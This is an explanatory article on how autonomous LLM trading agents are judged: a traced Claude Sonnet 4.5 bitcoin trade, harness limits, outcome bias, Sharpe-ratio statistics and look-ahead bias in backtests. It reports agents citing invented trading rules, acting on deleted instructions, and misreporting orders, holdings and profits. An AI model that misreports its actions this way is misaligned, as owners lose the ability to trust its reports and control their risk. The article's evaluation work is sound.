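# Judging the decisions of autonomous AI trading agents: what "safe" and "reliable" mean and how they are tested

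## What is an AI trading agent, and what is an evaluator asked to judge?

An AI trading agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decide what to buy and sell in a financial market. It places orders without a person approving each one. Such agents already handle real money. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' own cryptocurrency for 21 days. Retail brokers have begun to offer something similar, including Robinhood, according to harbourfrontquant's *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*.

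Owners, brokers, researchers and regulators have to judge these programs, and they usually start by asking whether the agent made money. But a profitable agent isn't necessarily skilled, reliable or safe, and having one of these qualities doesn't guarantee the others. The steps between the model receiving a price and the agent buying a coin help explain why.

### One trade, from prompt to exit

In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency on Hyperliquid, an online exchange, with no human intervention. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reproduces the record of one trade by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

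Every two or three minutes, ordinary code assembled a text prompt and sent it to the model. The prompt contained recent prices and volumes for six coins, some standard indicators of price movement, and the state of the account. On the morning of 19 October, bitcoin stood at $107,982.50 and the account at $10,258.87. The model had no other view of the market, so a fault in the prompt undermines the model's decisions, however good its reasoning. The model can also misread correct numbers. In early versions, Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest and said so in a note, but several models still read them in the opposite order and so got the direction of the market backwards. Another version used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, and the agents sometimes hesitated.

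Claude then wrote an analysis in which it checked a position it already held in another coin, reviewed the remaining coins, and chose bitcoin, which it described as breaking upwards with strong momentum. The prompt had given two readings of the MACD, an indicator that compares a faster and a slower average of the price. Claude cited the short-term reading, which was positive, but never mentioned the four-hour reading, which was still negative, though rising. Discounting the four-hour reading may have been defensible, but the record doesn't show whether Claude weighed it or missed it.

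Reasoning can also go wrong in cruder ways, such as when an agent cites instructions that don't exist. In pre-launch tests, Barton and colleagues found that 57% of sell decisions cited trading rules the models had made up, some with official-sounding names like "Rule A". *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, describes an agent that ran 31 of its 32 positions under deleted strategy text and was still citing that text three weeks later.

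Many agents can call tools at this step to have the surrounding code fetch news, run a calculation or place an order. Nof1 left tools out and had the model return a structured reply, which code then turned into an order. Claude returned instructions to buy 0.62 bitcoin at 20 times leverage, then sell either at $111,000 to take the profit or at $106,361 to cut the loss.

This was a long position, a bet that the price will rise. A short position is a bet that it will fall. Leverage means holding a position larger than the collateral, the money put up for it. Here, about $3,350 of collateral backed 0.62 bitcoin worth about $67,000. The position was more than six times the size of the whole account, so a 1% move in bitcoin's price changed the account's value by about 6.5%. If losses reduce the collateral too far, the exchange forcibly closes the position, which is called liquidation. In this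 case, that would have happened at $103,972, less than 4% below the purchase price.

Tool calls and orders can fail without anyone noticing. In one of their model comparisons, Barton and colleagues found that 14.9% of tool calls had failed even though the transport software marked the replies as successful. An agent that does not check the contents of the reply carries on as if it had the data or position it asked for.

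The exchange then filled (carried out) the order at $108,026. That was $43.50, or about 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), above the price in the prompt. This difference, called slippage, is one of the costs of trading, along with fees and the gap between the prices at which other people will buy and sell. These costs look trivial on a single trade but add up when an agent trades often. In Nof1's early runs, the agents kept taking tiny gains, which were wiped out by fees.

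Filling can also fail halfway, which is worse. During one 48-hour window in the later DX fleet, purchases went through, but a software quota left 24 of 35 new positions without the automatic order meant to limit their losses.

Once the account held the bitcoin, every new prompt listed it. Claude reviewed the position 443 more times over 15 hours and 44 minutes and kept it each time, until the price crossed $111,000 and the exit order sold it automatically for a gain of roughly $1,840 before fees. These models can have trouble sticking to a plan. A small Qwen model in Nof1's trials set a target of half a percent above its purchase price, miscalculated that target, and noticed the error later. It then hesitated and held the position when it could have taken the profit.

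Many agents finish by reporting their actions to their owner, and the same fallible model writes the report. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reports buying one million shares after submitting an order for one hundred thousand. An agent may also misjudge its own cash, holdings or profit. Barton and colleagues do not accept an agent's own profit figures as evidence and instead calculate profit from the recorded fills. Some of their agents had claimed income from funding, a periodic payment between traders, on a venue that paid none.

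### What the older trading programs do

Computers traded long before language models existed. A classic rule-based algorithm might buy a stock when its 50-day average price rises above its 200-day average and sell when it drops back below. An evaluator can read that rule, and the same prices always produce the same orders. Later systems used machine learning to predict prices or returns. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) notes that they typically did so without an explicit chain of reasoning.

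A trading agent can take in a profit warning, its owner's instructions in plain English and its own earlier notes, and the model decides what to do with them without a rule fixed in advance. This flexibility is what makes such agents attractive, but it also means the old methods of checking are no longer enough. An evaluator has no rule to read, and the same prompt can produce different orders on different tries because models usually pick their words partly at random. The evaluator can read the agent's written reason for a trade, but that reason may not be what produced the trade.

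The line between an AI trading agent and a conventional trading algorithm is blurry. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) distinguish adaptive agents, which choose their own tools and steps as they go, from procedural agents, which call a language model at set stages of a fixed sequence. A procedural agent with tight limits is fairly close to a conventional algorithm that uses a language model for some of its steps.

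### The vocabulary of a test

The simplest score is the return: how much the account grew or shrank. The Sharpe ratio sets the return against how bumpy it was:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) ÷ standard deviation of the returns above the risk-free rate

The risk-free return is what the money would have earned in something like short-term government bills, and the standard deviation measures how widely the returns scatter around their average. If an agent beats bills by 1% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 4%, its monthly ratio is 0.25. Multiplying by the square root of 12 gives a yearly ratio of about 0.87. An evaluator therefore needs to know which period a ratio covers. The prompt in Claude's bitcoin trade included a Sharpe ratio of 0.018 for an account that had gained 2.6% in 40 hours, which can hardly be a yearly figure.

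Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak in the account's value to a later low. An account that rises from $10,000 to $12,000, falls to $9,000 and ends at $13,000 has a maximum drawdown of 25%, even though it gained 30% overall.

Part of any return comes from exposure, which means holding the whole market or a common style of stock, such as fast-growing companies. This takes no skill at picking stocks. If the market gains 12% and an agent that holds a bit of everything also gains 12%, exposure explains the whole gain. Alpha is the return left after accounting for exposures.

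Evaluators test trading agents in two main ways. In a backtest, the agent trades on recorded market data. In a live test, it trades the market as it unfolds, with real money or with simulated money at live prices. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, notes that a live test cannot leak the future to the agent, but each trading day happens only once, so a model released next year can never take the same test. Anyone can repeat a backtest, but a language model may have read about the period it covers, so evaluators record the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end.

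Evaluators should also vary the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. In Wang's backtests, the returns from two runs of the same model that differed only in the seed were 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

### Profitable, skilled, reliable, safe

A profitable agent has made money, after costs, over some stretch of time. This is a fact about the past.

A skilled agent makes choices that are better than chance, given what it could have known at the time. Decision quality is how sound a single choice was by that standard, regardless of its outcome.

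A reliable agent acts on correct facts, does what it says it does, and behaves consistently across runs and conditions. A safe agent keeps its losses within a limit, stays within its authority and the law, and does not harm others in the market.

A good record, skill, reliability and safety are different things, as an invented case shows. Suppose 1,000 agents each stake everything they have on a coin flip, double or nothing, five times in a row. About 31 of them will finish with 32 times their money. Each of those 31 has an excellent record but no skill. It may be reliable, if it told its owner it would flip coins, but it shouldn't be called safe, because it risked losing everything on each flip.

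A trading agent can lose money and still be reliable and safe. Suppose an agent is told to hold an index fund, which tracks the whole market. It buys the fund, keeps it, and reports the holding correctly every day. The market falls by 20%, and the account falls with it. The agent showed no talent for picking stocks, but it was entirely reliable. It was also safe if its owner had accepted the market risk and the agent had borrowed nothing, because without borrowing the loss could not exceed what the owner put in.

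The third agent really is skilled. It finds bets that double its stake 60% of the time and lose it otherwise, but it has no loss limit and stakes the whole account on each one. Averaged over all possible outcomes, ten such bets multiply the money by about six, but the chance of surviving all ten is only 0.6%. The average is high because about six accounts in a thousand end up 1,024 times larger, while the other 994 are empty.

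Good judgement and sensible limits are not enough if the agent's reports are false. If the agent reports holding a million shares when it holds a hundred thousand, an owner who takes an opposite position elsewhere to reduce the risk ends up with a large bet that nobody chose.

Engineers divide the ground a little differently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people, and split reliability into four parts: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (confidence that matches how often the agent is right) and safety, by which they mean limited harm when something fails. They treat all of these as independent of capability. Even so, they leave safety out of their overall reliability score, on the ground that averaging hides rare disasters. They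 score it on its own:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

Their scheme rates severity from 0.25 for a low-grade violation to 1 for the worst. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 4 tasks out of 100 scores 0.99, and so does an agent that does something catastrophic in 1 task out of 100. The second agent is far more dangerous to a trading account. Claude reconsidered its bitcoin position 443 times in less than a day. If each decision carried an independent 1% chance of ruin, an account would survive all 443 about once in 86 attempts. Evaluators therefore need to judge safety separately and consider the worst case as well as the score.

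### The harness, and why the model is only half the agent

None of these four words applies to a language model by itself. A model produces text, and the harness turns that text into trades. The harness includes the prompts, data feeds, tools, settings, limits and the code that sends the orders. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) is one of several recent papers that define an agent as a model plus a harness.

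Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word to the tack that ties a horse to a cart, and names four things a harness must have. It needs a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result, an interface to the outside world, some management of what enters the model's context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. (Engineers also call the software that runs a benchmark a harness. That kind grades the work from outside, while an agent's harness acts during it.)

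The last of Macedo's conditions matters most for safety. A model might write an order to spend 50% of an account on a coin when the intended amount was 5%. A harness that rejects any order above 10% of the account would block it with no loss, while one that sends orders straight to the exchange would put half the account in a single coin. Both agents have the same model and make the same mistake, but only the first has a bounded loss on that order.

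A limit written into the prompt is weaker than the same limit written into code. Barton and colleagues used both kinds in their deployment. Sliders for trading activity and risk appetite changed only the text the model received. Caps on trade size and slippage were enforced outside the model, so an order that broke them could not go through. The agent's side of the system could swap coins but could not withdraw funds or change its owner's settings.

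Prompts do affect how agents trade. When Wang added one rule to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cut its share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points on average, and the share fell in all six paired comparisons. Barton and colleagues reduced the made-up sell rules from 57% to 3% of sell decisions, largely by rewording the prompt. But the made-up rules did not disappear, and a prompt rule that the model usually follows doesn't limit the loss when the model breaks it.

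An evaluator therefore has to judge the whole system, and a test result applies only to the model version, prompts, tools, settings and limits that were tested. If the owner later moves a risk slider from 2 to 5, or the vendor swaps in a newer model, the agent now trading has not been tested.

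## Why does a profit not show that a decision was good?

Suppose two trading agents buy the same contract, which pays $100 if a company beats its profit forecast and nothing if it misses. Given all the information available that morning, the company has a 60% chance of beating the forecast, so the contract is worth $60 on average. One agent pays $40 and the other pays $80.

| | Company beats the forecast (60%) | Company misses (40%) | Average result |
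|---|---|---|---|
| Good decision: pay $40 | Gains $60, as it deserved | Loses $40 through bad luck | +$20 |
| Bad decision: pay $80 | Gains $20 through good luck | Loses $80, as it deserved | −$20 |

The $80 purchase is a bad decision, but it makes money six times out of ten, as often as the $40 purchase does. Knowing only that an agent made a profit therefore gives an evaluator no evidence about which purchase it made. The size of the profit would reveal the price paid, but the evaluator could have looked up that price before the result came in.

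Decisions in real markets are harder to judge because nobody knows the true odds, such as the 60% above. In its bitcoin trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stood to gain $2,974 per coin at its upper exit price or lose $1,665 at its lower one. Ignoring costs, that is a good bet if the price has more than a 36% chance of reaching the upper exit first. But 36% is also the chance it would have if the price moved at random, with no tendency to rise or fall. An agent that bought at random moments and set the same exits would make the same profit as Claude in about 36 trades out of 100. One winning trade therefore can't show whether Claude had good reason to expect a rise or was lucky.

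### Outcome bias

Most people accept that a profit does not show a decision was good when somebody explains it, but they still judge decisions by their results. Psychologists call this habit outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988) ran the classic experiments, reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They told their subjects everything the decision maker knew, including the odds, so that the result gave no further information about how good the decision was.

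In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students rated this same decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

Another experiment used money, which left less room to suspect that the decision maker knew something extra. A man chooses between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average, and a fair roulette wheel settles the gamble. On a scale from −30 to 30, subjects rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The wheel's result also affected their ratings when he took the sure $200, which averaged 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

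The last experiment is the closest to owning a trading agent, because it measured willingness to let somebody else decide. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate choose between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red and half black, and nobody knew the mix in the other, the mystery deck. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense after a black card, which was a hint that the mystery deck had fewer red cards than black, but it was a small mistake after a red card.

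Some students rewarded the mistake when it was followed by wins. Of the 29 who read that the classmate had won both times, 13 became more willing to hand over the choice and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate had lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

These groups of students were fairly small, but a later study found the same effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The 44 participants who said that the outcome should not count showed the bias too.

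Results also affect how people judge those who invest for them. *Good decision vs. good results* (König-Kersting, Pollmann and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments in which one person made a risky investment on another's behalf. The random result strongly affected how the owner of the money rated and paid the investor. When owners had asked for a particular level of investment, they were happier with an investor who ignored the request and got lucky than with one who followed it and lost. Someone who judges trading agents this way will give more money to an unsafe agent that broke its limits and made a profit than to one that kept to them and lost.

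Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which it is still reasonable to learn from results. First, the decision maker may have known things that the judge doesn't, so a good result hints that the knowledge was sound. Second, the odds may be unknown, as with the mystery deck, where each card gives a little information about the mix. A stored prompt reveals much of what an agent knew, but the odds in a market are unknown even to somebody who has read the prompt. An evaluator therefore still needs outcomes, and the difficulty is that it takes many of them.

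### How long a record has to be

The Sharpe ratio, which sets return against variability, is the usual score for a trading record. Any measured ratio is an estimate, because the same agent would have scored differently in a luckier year. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically lands from the truth. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived it, and Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give the yearly version:

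standard error ≈ √[(1 + SR² ÷ 2q) ÷ y]

Here SR is the agent's true yearly ratio, q is the number of returns measured per year and y is the number of years. An agent with no skill and no exposure to a rising market has a true ratio of zero, so the formula simplifies to 1 ÷ √y. After one year the standard error is about 1, and roughly one such agent in six will show a ratio above 1 by luck. After a 17-day contest, y is 17 ÷ 365 and the standard error is about 4.6. A measured yearly ratio of 5 would be exceptional over a decade, but after 17 days it is barely more than one standard error from zero.

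Measuring the account more often doesn't help. Bailey and colleagues point out that q drops out of the formula when SR is zero. The average return over a year depends on where the account started and where it ended. Hourly prices show the path between those two points, which improves the estimate of variability but not the estimate of the average.

To test whether a Sharpe ratio can be distinguished from luck, researchers divide it by its standard error to get a t-ratio. This is roughly SR × √y, where SR is the annual Sharpe ratio and y is the length of the record in years. The usual 5% threshold is a t-ratio of 1.96. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 reaches this threshold on average after 1.96² years, or nearly four, but about half of such agents would still fall short at that point. An agent needs a record of nearly eight years to have an 80% chance of passing.

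A true ratio of 1 is also a generous assumption. In *What survives honest evaluation* (Gencay, 2026), a fund tracking the US stock market had a ratio of 0.85 from 2017 to 2025, which were good years. Gencay estimates that a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years. One well-documented strategy, which holds assets that have been rising, made 55% over those nine years but reached a t-ratio of only about 1.5. A portfolio with randomly chosen weights made 23%. Companies replace their language models far more often than that, so few agents will trade unchanged for long enough to show whether their profits came from skill or luck.

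The formula also assumes that each return is independent of the one before and that returns follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Lo warns that multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 can give a misleading yearly ratio. If good months tend to follow good months, a year's returns vary more than the conversion implies, and the yearly ratio comes out too high.

### The best of many

Those calculations apply to an agent picked before the results came in. People usually look at the winner, whose record needs a tougher standard. An unskilled agent has about a 16% chance of finishing at least one standard deviation above average. If eight of them trade independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.84⁸, or about 75%.

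Bailey and colleagues give a formula for how good the best of N unskilled tries will look, measured in standard deviations above average:

expected best ≈ (1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))

γ is a constant of about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z(p) is the value that a normally distributed number stays below with probability p. For N = 100 the two Z values are 2.33 and 2.68, and the answer is about 2.5. The standard error after one year is 1, so the best of 100 unskilled strategies has an expected one-year Sharpe ratio of about 2.5. Ten tries are enough for 1.57.

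| Length of record | Standard error | Range for 95% of unskilled agents | Expected best of 8 | Expected best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 days | 4.6 | −9.1 to 9.1 | 6.6 | 12 |
| 3 months | 2.0 | −3.9 to 3.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | −2.0 to 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 4 years | 0.5 | −1.0 to 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Barton and colleagues followed 3,505 agents for 21 days. If the agents in a fleet of that size had no skill and traded independently, the best of them would have an expected yearly ratio of around 15 after the same number of days.

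An agent's owner may also never see the failed tries. If a developer tests 100 prompts and launches the best one, the owner sees only that prompt's results. Bailey and colleagues calculate that, with five years of data, a developer who tries more than 45 independent strategies is almost guaranteed to find one with a measured Sharpe ratio of 1 and a true ratio of zero. The problem is worse when agents write, test and rewrite their own strategies because, as Gencay notes, an agent can run dozens of tests before its operator sees any results.

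The same effect occurs outside trading. In *SOTA or Luck*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined the ranking of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks. Two models tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that selection inflated the top score by 0.9 percentage points, and they place 13 models in a leading group that the test can't separate. A trading contest has fewer than 500 separate tasks, because every entrant trades the same market over the same period.

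### Deflating the winner

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposes a correction for the number of strategies tried. It compares a strategy's Sharpe ratio with the ratio that the luckiest of N unskilled tries would probably have reached, rather than with zero, as an ordinary test does.

Gencay applied the method to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which devised a hundred strategies for trading large US stocks and tested them on data from 2017 to 2021. The best had a yearly ratio of 1.69, against 1.15 for simply holding the stocks. The calculation goes like this:

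1. Count the tries and measure how widely their Sharpe ratios scatter. The system had logged 102 tries, with a standard deviation of just under 0.5.
2. Work out the threshold. The best of 102 unskilled tries lies about 2.5 standard deviations above average, which put the threshold at 1.21.
3. Subtract the threshold from the winner's ratio: 1.69 − 1.21 = 0.48.
4. Divide by the standard error. For five years of data this is about 1 ÷ √5, or 0.45, and the result is 1.07.
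5. Convert the result into a probability with the normal distribution. This gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86, short of the usual pass mark of 0.95.

The full formula refines step 4 by allowing for returns that do not follow the normal distribution:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²)]

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period (such as a day), SR₀ is the threshold on the same scale, T is the number of returns, and Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. Skewness is negative when extreme returns tend to be losses. Kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are, and is 3 for the normal distribution.

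The same strategy would have scored above 0.999 if it had been the only one tried. Over the next four years, its ratio was 0.18 and it gained 4.7%, while holding the stocks gained 40.8%.

Step 1 is the weak point, because similar tries aren't really separate. Gencay's agent used only 22 distinct combinations of indicators in its hundred strategies. If an evaluator had counted each combination as one try, with the same scatter, the threshold would have been about 0.93, and the strategy, at 0.96, would have passed instead of failing. Counting all 102 tries was probably too harsh, but counting 22 would probably have been too lenient, because changing a setting can change a strategy a good deal. Committing to one strategy in advance avoids this problem, because the threshold for a single try is zero.

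A deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95 doesn't mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being skilled. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion among five common errors. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 agents are skilled, and that a test passes half of the skilled agents and 5% of the others. Then 5 skilled agents pass along with about 50 unskilled ones, so an agent that passes has less than a one in ten chance of being skilled. That chance depends on both the test and the share of agents that are skilled, and nobody knows that share for trading agents.

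### A spotless record before the disaster

Some ways of trading, such as selling insurance against a market crash, produce steady small gains and an occasional huge loss. An agent can also produce this pattern by accident if it takes every small profit but holds losing positions to wait for a recovery.

Suppose such an agent gains 1% in an ordinary month and has a 2% chance each month of losing 60%. Its expected monthly return is

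0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 60% = −0.22%

The strategy loses money on average, but the chance of getting through a year without the large loss is 0.98¹², or 78%. In that case, the owner sees twelve gains in a row and a return of 12.7%. The chance of avoiding the loss for five years is 30%. When the loss does come, the account needs almost eight years of 1% monthly gains to recover.

Using the Sharpe ratio does not prevent this mistake. Twelve identical gains have no variation, so the calculation divides by zero and the ratio is infinite. Real returns would vary a little, but the ratio would still be very high.

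Lopez de Prado (2017) sets out a correction for lopsided returns, in which negative skewness and frequent extremes both increase the standard error of the Sharpe ratio. For an agent with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.3, a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 20 make the standard error about 50% larger than normally distributed returns would, so the record has to be more than twice as long to give the same precision. But the evaluator has to estimate skewness from the record itself, and can't detect the lopsidedness if the large loss hasn't happened yet.

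Waiting for more months without a disaster is also impractical. With these gains and losses, the agent breaks even on average if the monthly chance of disaster is 1 in 61. To rule out a chance that high at the 5% level, an evaluator would need 182 disaster-free months in a row, or just over fifteen years. After one disaster-free year, the monthly chance could still be as high as 22%. It is quicker to examine how the agent could lose 60%: how much leverage it uses, how much it puts into one position, and whether code outside the model enforces a limit on losses.

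### Doesn't an agent make hundreds of decisions?

A defender of track records could reply that these calculations suit a fund manager who makes a few big bets a year, but that a trading agent may make hundreds of decisions in a month, which should give enough results to judge it by.

Profits can sometimes show that an agent has an edge. Suppose an agent makes even-money bets and wins 55% of them. If the bets are independent, the standard error of its winning rate is 0.5 ÷ √n, and the 5-point edge reaches the 5% significance threshold on average after about 384 bets. A firm that trades thousands of times a day can therefore gather convincing evidence within months, as Gencay acknowledges. This fits the earlier formula, because many small independent bets, each with an edge, produce a very high true Sharpe ratio, which takes less time to detect.

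But the bets have to be independent, and a language model's trades often aren't. Claude's 443 reviews of its bitcoin position all concerned one purchase with one result. Positions in different coins overlap as well, because cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together. If n positions have equally variable results and every pair has a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated results, 1 for identical ones), they carry as much information as

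n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent positions. Suppose an agent opens 20 positions a day for 20 days, and positions opened on the same day have a correlation of 0.5. Each day's 20 positions are worth 1.9 independent ones, so the 400 trades are worth about 38. The standard error of the winning rate is then 8 percentage points where it would have been 2.5, and a 5-point edge disappears in the noise. Adding more coins barely helps, because at that correlation even a thousand positions on the same day are worth less than two.

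Running many copies of the agent has the same drawback, since copies that read the same prices with the same model will often make the same trade. An evaluator can remove some of the effect of shared market movement by comparing each choice with random choices made at the same moment. But four hundred trades in a rising month still don't show how the agent behaves in a crash. To test that, the evaluator has to wait for a crash or use data from a past one.

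## Can an agent be tested on past markets that it may remember?

An evaluator can test how an agent handles a crash by backtesting it on market data from the 2020 crash. This is a fair test of a moving-average rule, which contains no knowledge of 2020. But a language model may have been trained on thousands of articles about that crash and the rebound that followed.

A backtest has look-ahead when it uses information that did not exist at the time of the simulated decision. That information can come from the model's memory, news with the wrong timestamps, or a list of companies drawn up years later. A backtest can also overstate an agent's performance without look-ahead if the developer leaves out trading costs, assumes that every order fills at the quoted price, or doesn't report how many other strategies failed.

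### What the model already knows

Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. It got the direction right 75% of the time, while always naming the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero. The 2022 correlation varied widely between models, with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

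Telling a model to ignore what it has learned about later events doesn't stop it from using that information. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on US facts tied to specific dates, such as inflation rates and month-end share prices, using multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score about 27%. GPT-5 scored 76%. When it was told to predict each fact as if it were the last day of the month before, it marked 1% of its answers as already known, down from 39%, but its accuracy fell only to 75%. In one case, it marked Intel's closing share price for January 2021 as not known and then correctly "predicted" $55.51, which a backtest would have counted as a forecast.

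Asking the model whether it knows a fact is no better. GPT-5 answered yes for only 38% of the facts, and it was right about 61% of those for which it answered no.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents trade on this knowledge. It ran five published agent designs on Nasdaq-100 stocks, all using GPT-4o, and compared their results in two half-year periods. The market rose by almost the same amount in both, 13.8% in 2021 and 13.4% in 2024, but the second period came after GPT-4o's training data ended. Every agent did worse in the second period, with Sharpe ratios falling by 51% to 62%.

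This is what we would expect if the agents had been trading from memory, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. An annualized Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, and the five agents' results are not independent because they used the same model and traded the same stocks. Two markets with the same overall return can also suit different strategies. Wang's results are evidence against the memory explanation. GPT-5.6 Luna remembered 2022 well, but its forecasts from market data were no better when Wang included the companies' real names.

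In some tasks, a date alone can change a model's decision. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave models monthly snapshots of the US economy and asked them for hypotheses about where the market was heading. In one version, Jia shifted the date on every snapshot by five and a half years, so that an ordinary month might carry a date from the 2008 financial crisis. Many of the models gave more pessimistic hypotheses when the false date fell in a crisis. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap in pessimism between crisis months and calm months was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the answers by their false dates than by their true ones. All six 2026 models that Jia tested showed the effect.

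Recall alone therefore doesn't show how much a particular backtest is inflated. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) offers a more direct test. It estimates how likely the model is to have learned in training the outcome for each company and date, and checks whether its forecasts are more accurate where that likelihood is high. They were more accurate, both when the model predicted share returns from headlines and when it predicted companies' investment from earnings calls. For dates after the training cutoff, the link between likelihood and accuracy was no longer statistically significant.

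### News that arrives too early

Companies often publish their results after the US stock market closes at 16:00 New York time. Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date, so they pair a headline from 16:05 with a closing price set five minutes earlier. The simulated agent can then use the news to buy at a price set before it was published.

Wang measured the effect with a simple rule on data from 2026. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat forecasts or raised its outlook, and bets against the stock after a miss or a cut. Wang first matched news to trades by calendar date and traded from one close to the next. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade over 444 trades. Wang then released each headline at its minute of publication and traded at the next opening price, and the same rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade over 458 trades. The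 difference came from the 178 headlines published after the close, where the rule earned 103.0 basis points per trade with the first method and lost 8.3 with the second.

The price at which an order is filled matters as much as the headlines the agent sees. In another experiment, Wang showed language-model agents the evening's headlines too early but filled their orders at the next open. Their returns did not measurably improve, because the opening price already reflected the news. A developer who can't obtain exact publication times can therefore prevent much of the distortion by delaying the trade.

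Leaks like this are easy to introduce by accident, so evaluators need a way to find them. Wang's check replays an agent's recorded replies on copies of the market in which every price and headline after a chosen day is random. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, future data must have reached it. Wang tested the check by planting four kinds of leak, including the next day's return and a time-zone error, in 12 recorded runs. At first the check missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs, because the agents made decisions only every fifth trading day and none of the chosen days was a decision day. Once Wang moved the chosen days to decision days, the check caught all 48 planted leaks.

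Statistical corrections can't replace a check of this kind. Gencay built a strategy that had access to the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the period used for design and 51.5 in the period held back for evaluation, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, the maximum. Holding back data didn't reveal the leak because the held-back period contained it too. A Sharpe ratio of 35 is suspiciously high, but a smaller leak could produce a believable ratio of 2.

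### Survivors, costs and perfect fills

Wang's benchmark uses 56 companies that are large today. Buying equal amounts of all of them would have returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 17.2%. Nobody could have drawn up this list in January 2020, because it depends on which companies stayed large afterwards. An agent picking from it at random would probably have beaten the index. This distortion is called survivorship bias. To avoid it, an evaluator needs a list drawn up at the time, along with prices for companies that later failed or were bought. Gencay notes that complete data of this kind have to come from commercial suppliers.

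Trading costs can cancel out the profit from a real signal. When GPT-5.6 Luna rated the tone of headlines, its ratings had a weak but statistically significant relation to the next day's returns, even with correct publication times. But the ratings changed so fast that a strategy following them would have replaced 82% of its top-ranked stocks every day. Wang calculates that a cost of 2.7 basis points on each purchase and sale would have eliminated the gain.

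In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) tested whether optimistic assumptions about fills change the ranking of agents or only raise every score by about the same amount. Twelve trading policies, five of which took their signals from language models, traded the same artificial price paths. In the near-ideal setting, every order filled at once and in full. In the default setting, orders filled one step later, sometimes only in part, and large orders moved the price.

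Xue compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

Of the 66 possible pairs among the twelve policies, 6 switched order in calm markets (tau = 0.82) and 26 switched in highly volatile markets (tau = 0.21). The top five policies under near-ideal fills were all conventional strategies, while four of the top five under the default setting used language models, so the choice of setting could change a study's conclusion about language models.

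Xue points out that the result is narrow. It comes from two assets and 12 decisions per run, several policies had almost the same score, and the margins of error around 0.21 and 0.82 overlap. In a similar comparison of 11 policies, tau rose from 0.24 with two assets to 0.85 with ten. Rankings by total return, with a tau of 0.70 in the volatile markets, were also steadier than rankings by Sharpe ratio, because 12 returns are too few to estimate variability well. But a short contest with a few coins has similar weaknesses.

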